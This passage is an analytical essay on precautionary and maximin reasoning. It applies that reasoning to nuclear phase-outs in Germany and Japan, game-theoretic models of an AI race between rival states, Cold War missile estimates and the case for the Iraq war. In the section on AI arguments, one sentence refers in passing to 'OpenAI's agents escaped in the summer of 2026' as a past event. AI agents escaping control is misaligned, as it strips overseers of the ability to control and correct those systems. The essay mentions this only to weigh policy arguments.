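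*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly power plant data and a machine learning model to estimate the effects of closing more than half of Germany's nuclear capacity. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The paper estimates the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from burning more fossil fuel increased people's risk of death.

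Their first estimate of the cost, in the working paper *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019), was higher, at about $12 billion a year. According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, $8.7 billion of this came from a rise of about 12% in local air pollution, which killed roughly 1,100 people a year. That values each death at about $7.9 million. A separate preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths in total and greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 230 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. All of these estimates imply that the policy did substantial harm.

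A defender of the closures can answer that their purpose was to prevent a nuclear accident. The 2022 paper accounts for this and concludes that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. Suppose a severe accident would cost €500 billion. Closing the reactors, at a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, would be worthwhile only if they would otherwise have had such an accident about once every 60 to 170 years. Engineers can use decades of operating records to judge whether that rate is realistic.

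Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, studied how this affected deaths from cold. Power companies replaced nuclear energy with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but by only 15% in Chugoku, which had relied much less on nuclear power. These differences helped the economists separate the effect of prices from other changes after the disaster.

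The economists used monthly data for 21 cities from 2007 to 2014. Households cut their electricity use one or two months after a price rise, especially in winter, and very cold weather then killed more people. They estimate that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in those cities between 2011 and 2014. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so the same rate across the country would mean more than 4,500 deaths. By comparison, researchers project that radiation from the accident will eventually kill about 130 people.

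*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), an earlier version of the study, suggested that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. A research brief by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) adds that evacuating the area around the plant caused an estimated 1,232 deaths. If these count as deaths from the accident, its total is about 1,360, slightly more than the number of deaths from cold in the 21 cities. The claim that the shutdown was deadlier then depends on extending the 21-city result to the rest of Japan. But the evacuation was itself a precaution, so the deaths it caused could instead count as further evidence that precautions can be deadly.

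A more basic weakness of the comparison is that shutting down reactors after the accident could only prevent harm from future accidents. The deaths it caused should therefore be compared with the deaths those accidents would have caused, which the study does not estimate. However, the study counts only deaths linked to electricity prices, so any deaths from the extra air pollution would add to the shutdown's death toll.

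Neither study counts against the Rio version of the principle, which supports only cost-effective measures. In 2000 the European Commission adopted guidelines under which regulators should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Closing reactors and burning more coal also fails Steel's test. If a plausible route to catastrophe is enough reason to close a nuclear plant, it is also enough reason not to burn more coal, which contributes to climate change. A government could have passed the test by closing coal plants first and keeping the reactors until it had cleaner replacements.

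### False alarms and the choice of cases

Defenders of precaution answer that harmful overreactions are rare. In a chapter of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They found only four clear false alarms, including the 1976 US mass vaccination campaign against swine flu. In many of the other cases, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question.

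Steel makes a similar argument from history. As Boyer (2019), the same Boyer-Kassem who answered Peterson, summarises it in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, governments have often long delayed action on serious environmental problems, with very harmful results, but have relatively rarely rushed into harmful and unnecessary regulation. Steel concludes that policy needs a push towards caution to correct the imbalance.

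Hansen and Tickner started with examples that critics had chosen, so their figure of four in 88 shows that most of those examples were bad, not that precaution is mistaken only about 5% of the time. To find out how often precaution goes wrong, researchers would need to list precautionary measures when governments adopt them and follow every one, including those that nobody later writes about. How researchers count unsettled cases also matters, since some of them could still turn out to be false alarms.

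Excessive caution is also harder to detect than insufficient caution. Doctors may eventually see the victims of a dangerous chemical that a government failed to ban, but when a government bans a harmless one, people stop using it and there is little new evidence that it was safe. The patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug are similarly hard to identify. Historical lists of regulatory mistakes are therefore likely to contain too few cases of excessive caution.

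The nuclear studies have the opposite problem. A shutdown raises electricity prices and pollution within a few years, but the accident it is meant to prevent might not have happened for a century. A study of a short period will therefore usually measure the harms of a shutdown but miss its main benefit. Jarvis and colleagues reduce this problem by considering estimates of accident risk. Counting cases also leaves out how much harm each mistake does, and a few mistakes as harmful as the German closures could outweigh many successful bans.

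Boyer adds that Steel's historical evidence covers only health and environmental policies, although Steel applies the principle more widely. Good reasons for more caution about chemicals do not automatically apply to AI, still less to military competition. The historical record also provides no evidence about the worst outcome, because it could not include a case in which too little caution led to human extinction.

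### Precaution in arguments about AI

In 2019 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in a report that precaution undermines progress in AI in ten ways. It defined the precautionary principle as requiring innovators to prove that their technology is harmless, which is close to the Wingspread version. It proposed instead an "innovation principle", under which governments assume that most innovations benefit society and pose modest risks, and add safeguards where necessary.

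Nearly all of the ten items were forgone benefits, such as slower growth, higher prices and fewer choices for consumers. The last item, the only one about rivalry, was that precaution would reduce economic competitiveness and national security, especially for countries competing with China for global influence.

Daniel Castro, who co-wrote the report, complained of policies that were too focused on "hypothetical worst-case scenarios". That complaint was more reasonable in 2019 than after OpenAI's agents escaped in the summer of 2026. The innovation principle was also a poor answer to worries about catastrophe, because one technology can pose a catastrophic risk even if most innovations pose modest ones. ITIF could not consistently dismiss every argument about a harm that had not yet happened, because its warning about China was such an argument.

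*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the threat of extinction. It first argues that precaution has become a general principle of international law and now covers any existential risk to humanity, even outside environmental policy. It then argues that human rights law requires states to protect life, so they must act against such a risk before scientists agree that it is real. The paper contends that existing rules do not meet this duty because they deal with narrower problems such as privacy and consumer safety. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires a way to stop high-risk systems but does not directly address human extinction.

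The first step is disputed, and the paper acknowledges that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Sunstein quotes scholars who wrote in 1997 that opinion was divided on whether the principle had become binding custom. He also quotes a 2002 speech in which John Graham, by then a US official, accepted precautionary approaches to risk but compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. The United States is one of the two main competitors in AI, so its position on the principle matters a great deal in practice.

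Even if the duty exists, it does not rule out racing. A government could say it was meeting this duty by requiring safety tests while still developing AI as fast as possible. It could also argue that protecting its people's lives includes defending them against a hostile power with superior AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* warns that AI spreads more easily than nuclear weapons because it is code that anyone with enough computing power can run. This is a good reason for states to agree on common rules, but a weaker one for a single state to hold back alone, since others could build the same systems.

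### What carries over to AI competition

Environmental regulators also have to consider foreign competition. Sunstein mentions European farmers who called for precaution about genetically modified crops partly to keep out American crops. But the stakes were market share and food prices, and a government that had been too cautious could reverse its policy later. Climate change is closer to the AI case because one country's cuts achieve little if others keep polluting, though a country that keeps burning coal does not gain the power to rule those that stop.

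One of Sunstein's examples does involve an adversary. US Navy exercises may harm whales and other marine mammals, but restricting the exercises might leave the country less prepared for war. A strong precautionary principle forbids both the exercises and the restrictions. The harm from the restrictions depends on what other countries do, so it is harder to estimate than the harm from replacing nuclear power with coal. Still, cancelling a few exercises would be unlikely to give an enemy the decisive and lasting advantage that racing advocates fear from AI restraint.

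Rivalry also makes it harder to decide who should bear the burden of proof. If a company can't show that a new pesticide is safe, a regulator can refuse to approve it, and farmers carry on as before. A government that pauses its AI programme can't preserve the existing situation in the same way, because the rival may continue. Neither side could meet the burden of proof, because advocates of racing would have to prove that AI will remain under control, and advocates of restraint would have to prove that the rival won't dominate. Assigning the burden to either side therefore decides the policy against that side before anyone has weighed the evidence.

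Much of the harm from the nuclear shutdowns came from what replaced nuclear power, and the result would have been different if Germany had been able to replace its reactors with wind and solar power instead of coal. The value of AI restraint similarly depends on what replaces the work a country gives up. If developers in both countries work more slowly and test their systems more carefully, the risk of losing control falls. But if the rival builds the same systems first, with no better safeguards, the country that held back has given up its position without making anyone safer.

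## Worst-case reasoning when a rival is also choosing

The four-state table treats the rival's conduct as fixed, but a real rival has its own preferences and may choose partly by guessing what this government will do. Game theory, which studies such choices, gives maximin its strongest support, but only for games of pure conflict.

### Maximin in games of pure conflict

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose an army can guard only one of two depots. The northern depot holds 2 tonnes of supplies and the southern one holds 4. A raider attacks one depot and takes everything in it unless the army is guarding it. If the army guards the south two-thirds of the time, at random, it loses an average of 4/3 tonnes whichever depot the raider attacks. The raider can guarantee the same average by attacking the north two-thirds of the time, at random, so neither side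 can guarantee itself a better result.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a figure, as long as the players may choose at random. Maximin's pessimism is justified in these games because the opponent wants the worst result for you and, if capable, will bring it about. The army could even publish its probabilities without helping the raider. Rawls's image of an enemy assigning your place in society fits this kind of game well.

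*why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, an Alignment Forum post, gives the argument for maximin in such games and notes that it does not justify the rule in others. If a game isn't zero-sum, or has more than two players, one player is not generally trying to minimise another's score.

Competition over AI is not zero-sum, because both sides can lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that at most one country could win a race, and that humanity as a whole could lose control of AI. A rival may want to dominate its opponent, but it has no reason to want AI that nobody can stop.

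A model can come close to pure conflict if its scores leave out the danger from misaligned AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a security score equal to its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If the multiple is one, the two scores add up to zero. A country that pauses alone loses ground, so both race and cut safety to the minimum. The paper justifies these scores on the grounds that defeat by a rival is a more immediate danger than misaligned AI. But a country that cared only about its relative position would be indifferent to a catastrophe that ruined both sides equally.

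### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

Three simple games show what maximin recommends when both sides can lose. In each game, two governments choose between racing and restraint without knowing each other's choice. The table gives one government's scores, and the other's follow the same pattern.

| Game | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Maximin picks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
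| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Race |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Race |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Restraint |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores one point more than holding back, whatever the rival does. Both governments therefore race and score 2, although both would score 3 if neither raced. A government using maximin would race, but so would a government using any other rule that favours an option that is better in every case.

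The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each is tempted to go after a hare alone. A government in this game prefers to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. Mutual restraint is best for both governments. It is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither government could do better by changing only its own choice. Maximin still recommends racing, because the worst outcome of racing scores 2 and the worst outcome of restraint scores 1. If both governments follow maximin, they race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. A government that maximised expected value would instead hold back if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same.

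Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The worst outcome is a collision, which here means that both governments race. A government using maximin therefore holds back, and if both do, each scores 3. But this outcome is not stable, because a government that knows its rival will hold back can score 4 by racing. Unlike the army with the depots, a government playing chicken can be worse off if its rival knows it uses maximin.

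In all three games, each government is better off if its rival holds back, whatever its own policy. The worst case for either policy is therefore that the rival races. A government following maximin compares only its score for being left behind with its score for a joint race. It races if being left behind is worse and holds back if a joint race is worse.

*Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) derives all three games from a single payoff table. If neither side is very hostile, the game is a stag hunt when yielding to an aggressor is worse than a clash, and chicken when the clash is worse. Fear makes players more aggressive in a stag hunt but makes them back down in chicken.

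### The four-state example as a game

The four-state example can become any of several games, depending on *p*, the chance that AI is uncontrollable at racing speed. A government's expected score is 100 × (1 − *p*) if it races alone and 90 × (1 − *p*) in a joint race. Mutual restraint still scores 80, and being left behind still scores 0.

| Chance that AI is uncontrollable | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Resulting game |
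|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 95 | 0 | 85.5 | Racing is better for both |
| 0.15 | 80 | 85 | 0 | 76.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.30 | 80 | 70 | 0 | 63 | Stag hunt |

A government that averages over the danger from AI but assumes the worst about its rival will race in all three rows. It would race at any *p* below 1, because a joint race could then go well, whereas being left behind could not. If the government also assumed the worst about AI, the policies would tie again, each with a lowest score of 0.

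The example never becomes a game of chicken, because it assumes that a rival's uncontrollable AI is just as dangerous to a country that held back as to one that raced. Several published models of the AI race make the same assumption or a similar one.

### The RAND models and the trust dilemma

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. It assumes that exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that develops AGI receives a larger benefit than the other. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of developing it, and if only one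 accelerates, that country has the better chance. If either accelerates, both suffer the same loss, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and war.

The result depends on whether this shared cost exceeds the expected gain from accelerating alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first country to develop AGI gets 100 and the other gets 20, and that a country keeping to the baseline pace has a 25% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected benefit from 60 to 80, a gain of 20. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 20, and a stag hunt (which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game) if it is above 20.

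| Shared cost | Both baseline | Accelerate alone | Baseline alone | Both accelerate | Game |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 | Stag hunt |
| 10 if one accelerates, 40 if both do | 60 | 70 | 30 | 20 | Chicken |

Maximin recommends accelerating in the first two rows, however large the shared danger is. A country whose rival accelerates faces that danger whether or not it accelerates too, so the danger can't affect the comparison between being left behind and racing together. The study's finding that a large shared danger makes cooperation possible therefore doesn't help a government that assumes the worst about its rival.

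The last row changes one assumption, so that two accelerating countries create more danger than one. Abraham and colleagues rule out the game of chicken as unrealistic within their model because it would require, for example, accelerating to have a negative cost. But they also list their fixed shared cost as a limitation. If a second accelerating country adds more than 20 points of danger, a joint race becomes worse than being left behind, and the maximin choice changes from acceleration to restraint.

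The study also considers a repeated game in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn something from ordinary progress until then. Cooperation can then be stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 10 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, a country will keep to the baseline pace if doing so earns it about 1.1 points more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the advantage must be 10 points. Such a bonus for going slowly may be unrealistic, since faster progress often brings earlier revenue. Countries can also sustain cooperation by threatening to accelerate permanently after any breach, but this threat weakens as AGI gets closer because less time remains to punish a breach.

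A more recent RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repeated play. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the stable outcome is for each country to sabotage the other. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" based on AI breakthroughs and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Root then adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

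*The Manhattan Trap* argued in 2024 that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma". People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. According to the paper, if this is true, a rival might start a war to stop the other country from gaining that advantage, and losing control of such a powerful system would threaten even the country that built it. Each country should therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, and would race only if it expected the other to.

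The paper's illustrative scores, after correcting two that its table swaps, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for being left behind. With these scores, a country that maximises expected value should hold back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so verification of an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough. A country that follows maximin should race anyway, because the worst it can score is 1 if it races and 0 if it holds back.

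*The Manhattan Trap* goes too far when it suggests that any non-negligible chance of such dangers would make both countries prefer restraint. At a 15% chance of uncontrollable AI, the four-state example is still a prisoner's dilemma. The paper also describes a case where the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it develops superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will develop it if the United States does not. It assumes that Chinese success would be as bad as losing control, and concludes that a country concerned with its own survival would go ahead. The United States would hold back in this case only if it became confident that the chance of China going ahead was below 10%.

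### Whether a worse catastrophe deters racing

It seems obvious that countries would be less willing to race if losing control of AI would be more terrible. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this is wrong. The paper considers the moment when either of two countries could deploy AGI. The leader, which deploys first, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize *V*, of which the other country, the follower, gets a share *S*. If the system is unsafe, both countries suffer a loss *D*. Their expected scores are:

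- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels out of the comparison. Tan assumes the follower's share is close to zero. Leading is then better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI is safe, deploying it lowers a country's score by 10, and a catastrophe lowers every country's score by 100. A country would rather lead than follow if the prize exceeds 12.5, but it expects to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds 37.5. With a prize of 30, the leader's expected score is −6 and the follower's is −20, so each country rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by it. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If a catastrophe lowers scores by 1,000 instead, the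 lower threshold stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 262.5, so countries deploy at an expected loss for a wider range of prizes.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that does not launch a first strike avoids retaliation, so the expected harm from retaliation counts only against attacking. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive.

Overconfidence makes the AI race worse. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and a country thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 75%, the prize needed to make it deploy first falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If the loss is 200, it would deploy first for no prize. Here a greater fear of catastrophe encourages racing, because each country believes it is protecting the world from the other's mistakes.

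*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that each country can have a selfish reason to support a moratorium if the potential catastrophe is bad enough. In the paper's model, a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that wins after pausing has none. The 15% figure is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for superintelligence to be prohibited until it can be developed safely.

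A safe win scores 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat scores 0. A catastrophe scores −*C*, so *C* measures how much worse losing control is than being defeated, in units of the difference between defeat and victory. If two countries are equally capable and only one races, the racer has an 82% chance of winning at the lower of the levels of technological uncertainty that the paper considers. Its formulas then give these scores, rounded to two decimal places:

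| *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Game | Maximin picks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma | Race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Stag hunt | Race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing is always better | Restraint |

Mutual restraint becomes stable when *C* reaches about 1.6. At about 8.9, pausing becomes better even against a rival that races, and maximin switches to restraint. A government that considered rival domination as bad as losing control would set *C* at 0 and always race.

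Roussel and colleagues name the three situations in the table "Preemption", "Trust" and "Safe Harmony". In a fourth, "Subversion", the leading country pauses and the one behind races. This can happen when the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause. For *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader then prefers to pause whatever its rival does, but the country behind prefers to race. Under maximin, the two countries would make opposite choices here, although they face the same catastrophe and value it equally.

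Both papers assume that a loss of control harms the two countries equally, but they disagree about whether a country can make that loss less likely by holding back. In Tan's model it cannot, because the rival deploys anyway and its system is just as likely to fail. Roussel and colleagues assume that the risk is zero if both countries pause, about 12.3% if one races and 15% if both do. Pausing therefore reduces the risk by about 12.3 percentage points if the rival also pauses, and by about 2.7 points if the rival races. When *C* is large enough, even the smaller reduction outweighs the better chance of winning that comes from racing.

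That small reduction arises because the model gives a country that pauses an 18% chance of beating one that races. That chance might be realistic for a country that develops AI more carefully, but not for one that stops completely. If a country that stops has no chance of winning, the risk against a racing rival is 15% whether it stops or races. The harm from a catastrophe then cancels out, as Tan argues, and maximin always favours racing. Holding back might still reduce the risk if a rival under less pressure took more time over safety, but neither model includes this.

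The cancellation does not undermine the case for mutual restraint. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first, and omits the possibility that neither deploys. The paper defends this by treating the race as already under way, with the rival's acceleration as the default, and says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins. A worse catastrophe does count against racing if a government has good reason to think its rival would also hold back. But a government that assumes the worst about its rival has already ruled out mutual restraint, the outcome in which the size of the catastrophe matters most.

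The exact thresholds in the paper by Roussel and colleagues deserve little weight. Doubling the measure of technological uncertainty lowers the threshold for pausing while a rival races from about 8.9 to 2.2, and nobody knows the right value for that measure. Roussel and colleagues grant that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that governments and the public increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, signed by 28 countries. These show growing concern about AI, but *C* also depends on how bad a government thinks defeat would be, and fear of defeat may be growing too.

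### How a few aggressors can make everyone arm

A government in a stag hunt may be willing to hold back but suspect that its rival has different payoffs. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show that even a small suspicion of this kind can cause an arms race. In their model, two governments each decide whether to build new weapons, and each knows its own cost but not the other's. Nearly all governments would prefer that neither side armed, but a few have such low costs that they would arm whatever the other did. For every government, the worst outcome is to be unarmed against an armed rival.

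Suppose the cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, being the only one unarmed costs 12, and being the only one armed brings a benefit of 0.5. The 5% of governments with costs below 0.5 will always arm. A government that sees a 5% chance of facing one of them will arm too if its own cost is below about 1.1, which raises the share that arms to nearly 11%. Governments with slightly higher costs now have more to fear, so the share rises to 17%, then 25%, and after nine rounds of this reasoning it reaches 100%, even though 95% of governments would have preferred mutual restraint.

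The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of spiral in 1960. Baliga and Sjöström prove that it must end with everyone arming if governments with low costs are common enough, as they are in the example. If they are much rarer, the fear can die out before it spreads. The spiral also requires distrust on both sides, so it can't start if everyone knows one government's preferences.

Maximin leads to the same result in a single step. Being unarmed against an armed rival is the worst outcome, so a government that follows maximin will arm as soon as it accepts that its rival might.

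Governments that do use probabilities may be able to avoid the race by talking, even though nothing forces them to keep their word. Baliga and Sjöström describe an outcome in which governments with intermediate costs of arming say they are hawks and all others say they are doves. If both say hawk, neither arms, because each has revealed that it is not a committed aggressor. If one says hawk and the other dove, both arm. If both say dove, only those with very low costs arm. When committed aggressors are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls almost to zero.

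Such talks would not persuade a government that uses maximin. The committed aggressors also say they are doves, so a government that hears a peaceful message and stays unarmed might still face an armed rival.

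## How worst-case planning fared in the Cold War and before the Iraq war

During the Cold War, American officials had to decide how many nuclear weapons to build against a rival whose intentions they could not verify. Robert McNamara, then the US Secretary of Defense, explained their method in *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967), a speech he gave in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said the United States needed enough weapons to destroy an attacker's society even after a surprise attack on American forces, cities and industry. He said planners had to be conservative in estimating both what an enemy could do and what it wanted to do. "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case," he said, and on being able to cope with it.

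The word "plausible" serves the same purpose as Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a summary of McNamara's views, similarly limits planners to the worst conditions for the start of a war that they could "reasonably" postulate. Within that limit, likelihood mattered little. McNamara did not believe that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy America's retaliatory forces in a first strike. But he called the question irrelevant in a sense, because the United States would keep enough weapons to retaliate whatever the Soviets intended.

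Worst-case planning gave the United States a large margin of nuclear weapons. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200, and by McNamara's figures, 400 of them delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. Even if an attack had destroyed four-fifths of the alert weapons, the rest would have been enough to do this damage, provided they reached their targets.

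McNamara also said that a nuclear build-up by either side, or even the realistic prospect of one, triggers a reaction by the other, whatever their intentions (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction*, 2014). Each side plans for the worst, so the weapons one adds for safety raise the other's worst-case estimate. Suppose each country builds as many missiles as the highest plausible estimate of its rival's force, and that estimate is always 20% too high. If both start with 100 missiles, they will have 120 after one round, 144 after two and about 249 after five, although neither wants more than equality. Unlike the spiral in Baliga and Sjöström's model, this one requires no committed aggressors.

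McNamara's main example was missile defence. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he warned that a heavy defence of the whole country would give the Soviets a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. But in the same speech he announced a more limited system, directed against China.

### The missile gap

Around 1960, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the previous year's forecasts, which varied widely. By June 1961 the official estimate was 50 to 100 launchers, but a document in the State Department's published records soon described that as probably too high. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic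 Missile Forces* (1961) shows that analysts cut the figure to between 10 and 25 in September.

| Source of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Official estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

The 1960 forecasts were for missiles on launchers, while the later figures are for launchers. Even the lowest forecast for 1961 was at least twice the September estimate. The missile gap was in America's favour. The American Prospect reports that intelligence found only four Soviet ICBMs in place that year, even fewer than the September estimate, when the United States had 185.

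Analysts had assumed that the Soviets were steadily deploying their first ICBM. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model, while Soviet propagandists made the ICBM force look strong. Worst-case planners are vulnerable to this kind of bluff because a rival that exaggerates its strength gives them a reason to build more.

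In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara later said that the Air Force had misinterpreted the data without meaning to mislead anybody, and that he had agreed with the CIA. But the CIA's 1960 forecast was six times the top of the September 1961 range. Analysts had not overestimated every Soviet threat, though, as the new evidence confirmed their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe.

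By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBM launchers, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The mistaken forecasts cannot explain all of this buildup. In December 1962, more than a year after analysts had used better intelligence to lower those forecasts, McNamara advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, "double it and buy it". He thought the country could not risk having too few.

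### Forecasts that were too low

In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American forecasts with later Soviet deployments and found that, after the missile gap, the forecasts had repeatedly been too low. He argued that governments would therefore have been wrong to discount worst-case planners' forecasts on the assumption that they were always too high.

Official records support him. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a history of its estimates, says that projections in the 1960s underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. An undated press clipping from McNamara's time in office, *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, reports that he had been claiming a lead of three or four to one and expecting it to last. According to a declassified estimate published by The Black Vault, the Soviets had about 1,527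 ICBM launchers by October 1972, roughly 500 more than the Minuteman force of 1967.

American fears then grew again. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes projections that the Soviet Union might have up to 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, at a time when the American ICBM force carried about 2,200. The article considers the resulting alarm unjustified. The United States still had more strategic warheads in total, and its forces were better able to survive an attack.

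Wohlstetter's evidence is an argument for keeping a margin. Forecasts can be wrong in either direction, and spare weapons give a country some protection if its analysts underestimate the enemy. The evidence does not show how large the margin should be or whether doubling the requirement was sensible.

Wohlstetter also rejected McNamara's account of the arms race, calling the action-reaction idea a "portentous tautology". *Understanding the Arms Race* (Gray, 1982) cites Wohlstetter's view that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but adds that each superpower watched the other's weapons programmes almost desperately. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) still disputes the claim that other countries will hold back if the United States does. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, remarked that the Soviets built up whether the Americans built up or slowed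 down.

The Soviet build-up does not settle this dispute. If the Soviets were trying to match American missiles, as the CIA's history suggests, they may have been reacting several years late to the force McNamara had bought as a precaution. Or they may have wanted a large force for their own reasons, and would have built one even if the United States had stopped much earlier.

The Soviets expanded their nuclear and conventional forces together to guard against catastrophe. The CIA's history also concludes that this policy eventually destroyed the Soviet economy and contributed to the country's collapse.

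### The case for attacking Iraq

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials used worst-case reasoning to argue for attacking first. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to respond as if it were certain that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, even if the chance was only 1%.

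In an example from *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006), an attack that would kill 500,000 people has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is 5,000 lives a year. Stern and Wiener would add a premium because people find one mass disaster worse than the same number of separate deaths. Treating the attack as certain raises the expected loss to 500,000, so almost any war that might prevent it looks worthwhile.

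Stern and Wiener cite estimates of civilian deaths in the first years of the Iraq war that range from about 24,000 to 100,000 or more. If the danger carried 5,000 expected deaths a year, without the premium, the war would have had to remove it completely for about five years to save 24,000 lives, or for 20 years to save 100,000.

The doctrine is also selective. An official who treats a 1% chance of a terrorist attack as certain should do the same for a 1% chance that a war will lead to such an attack. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* makes this argument, which applies Sunstein's objection to military policy.

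Stern and Wiener argue that the US National Security Strategy of September 2002 in effect adopted the precautionary principle against terrorism. International law had traditionally accepted pre-emptive war, in which a country strikes an enemy that is about to attack. The new strategy also supported preventive war, against threats that were not yet imminent. American and British leaders also shifted the burden of proof, much as the Wingspread Statement does, by insisting that Saddam Hussein show he had no weapons of mass destruction. He could hardly have done so, because officials would have suspected him of hiding more weapons if he had disclosed some, and accused him of stonewalling if he had denied having any.

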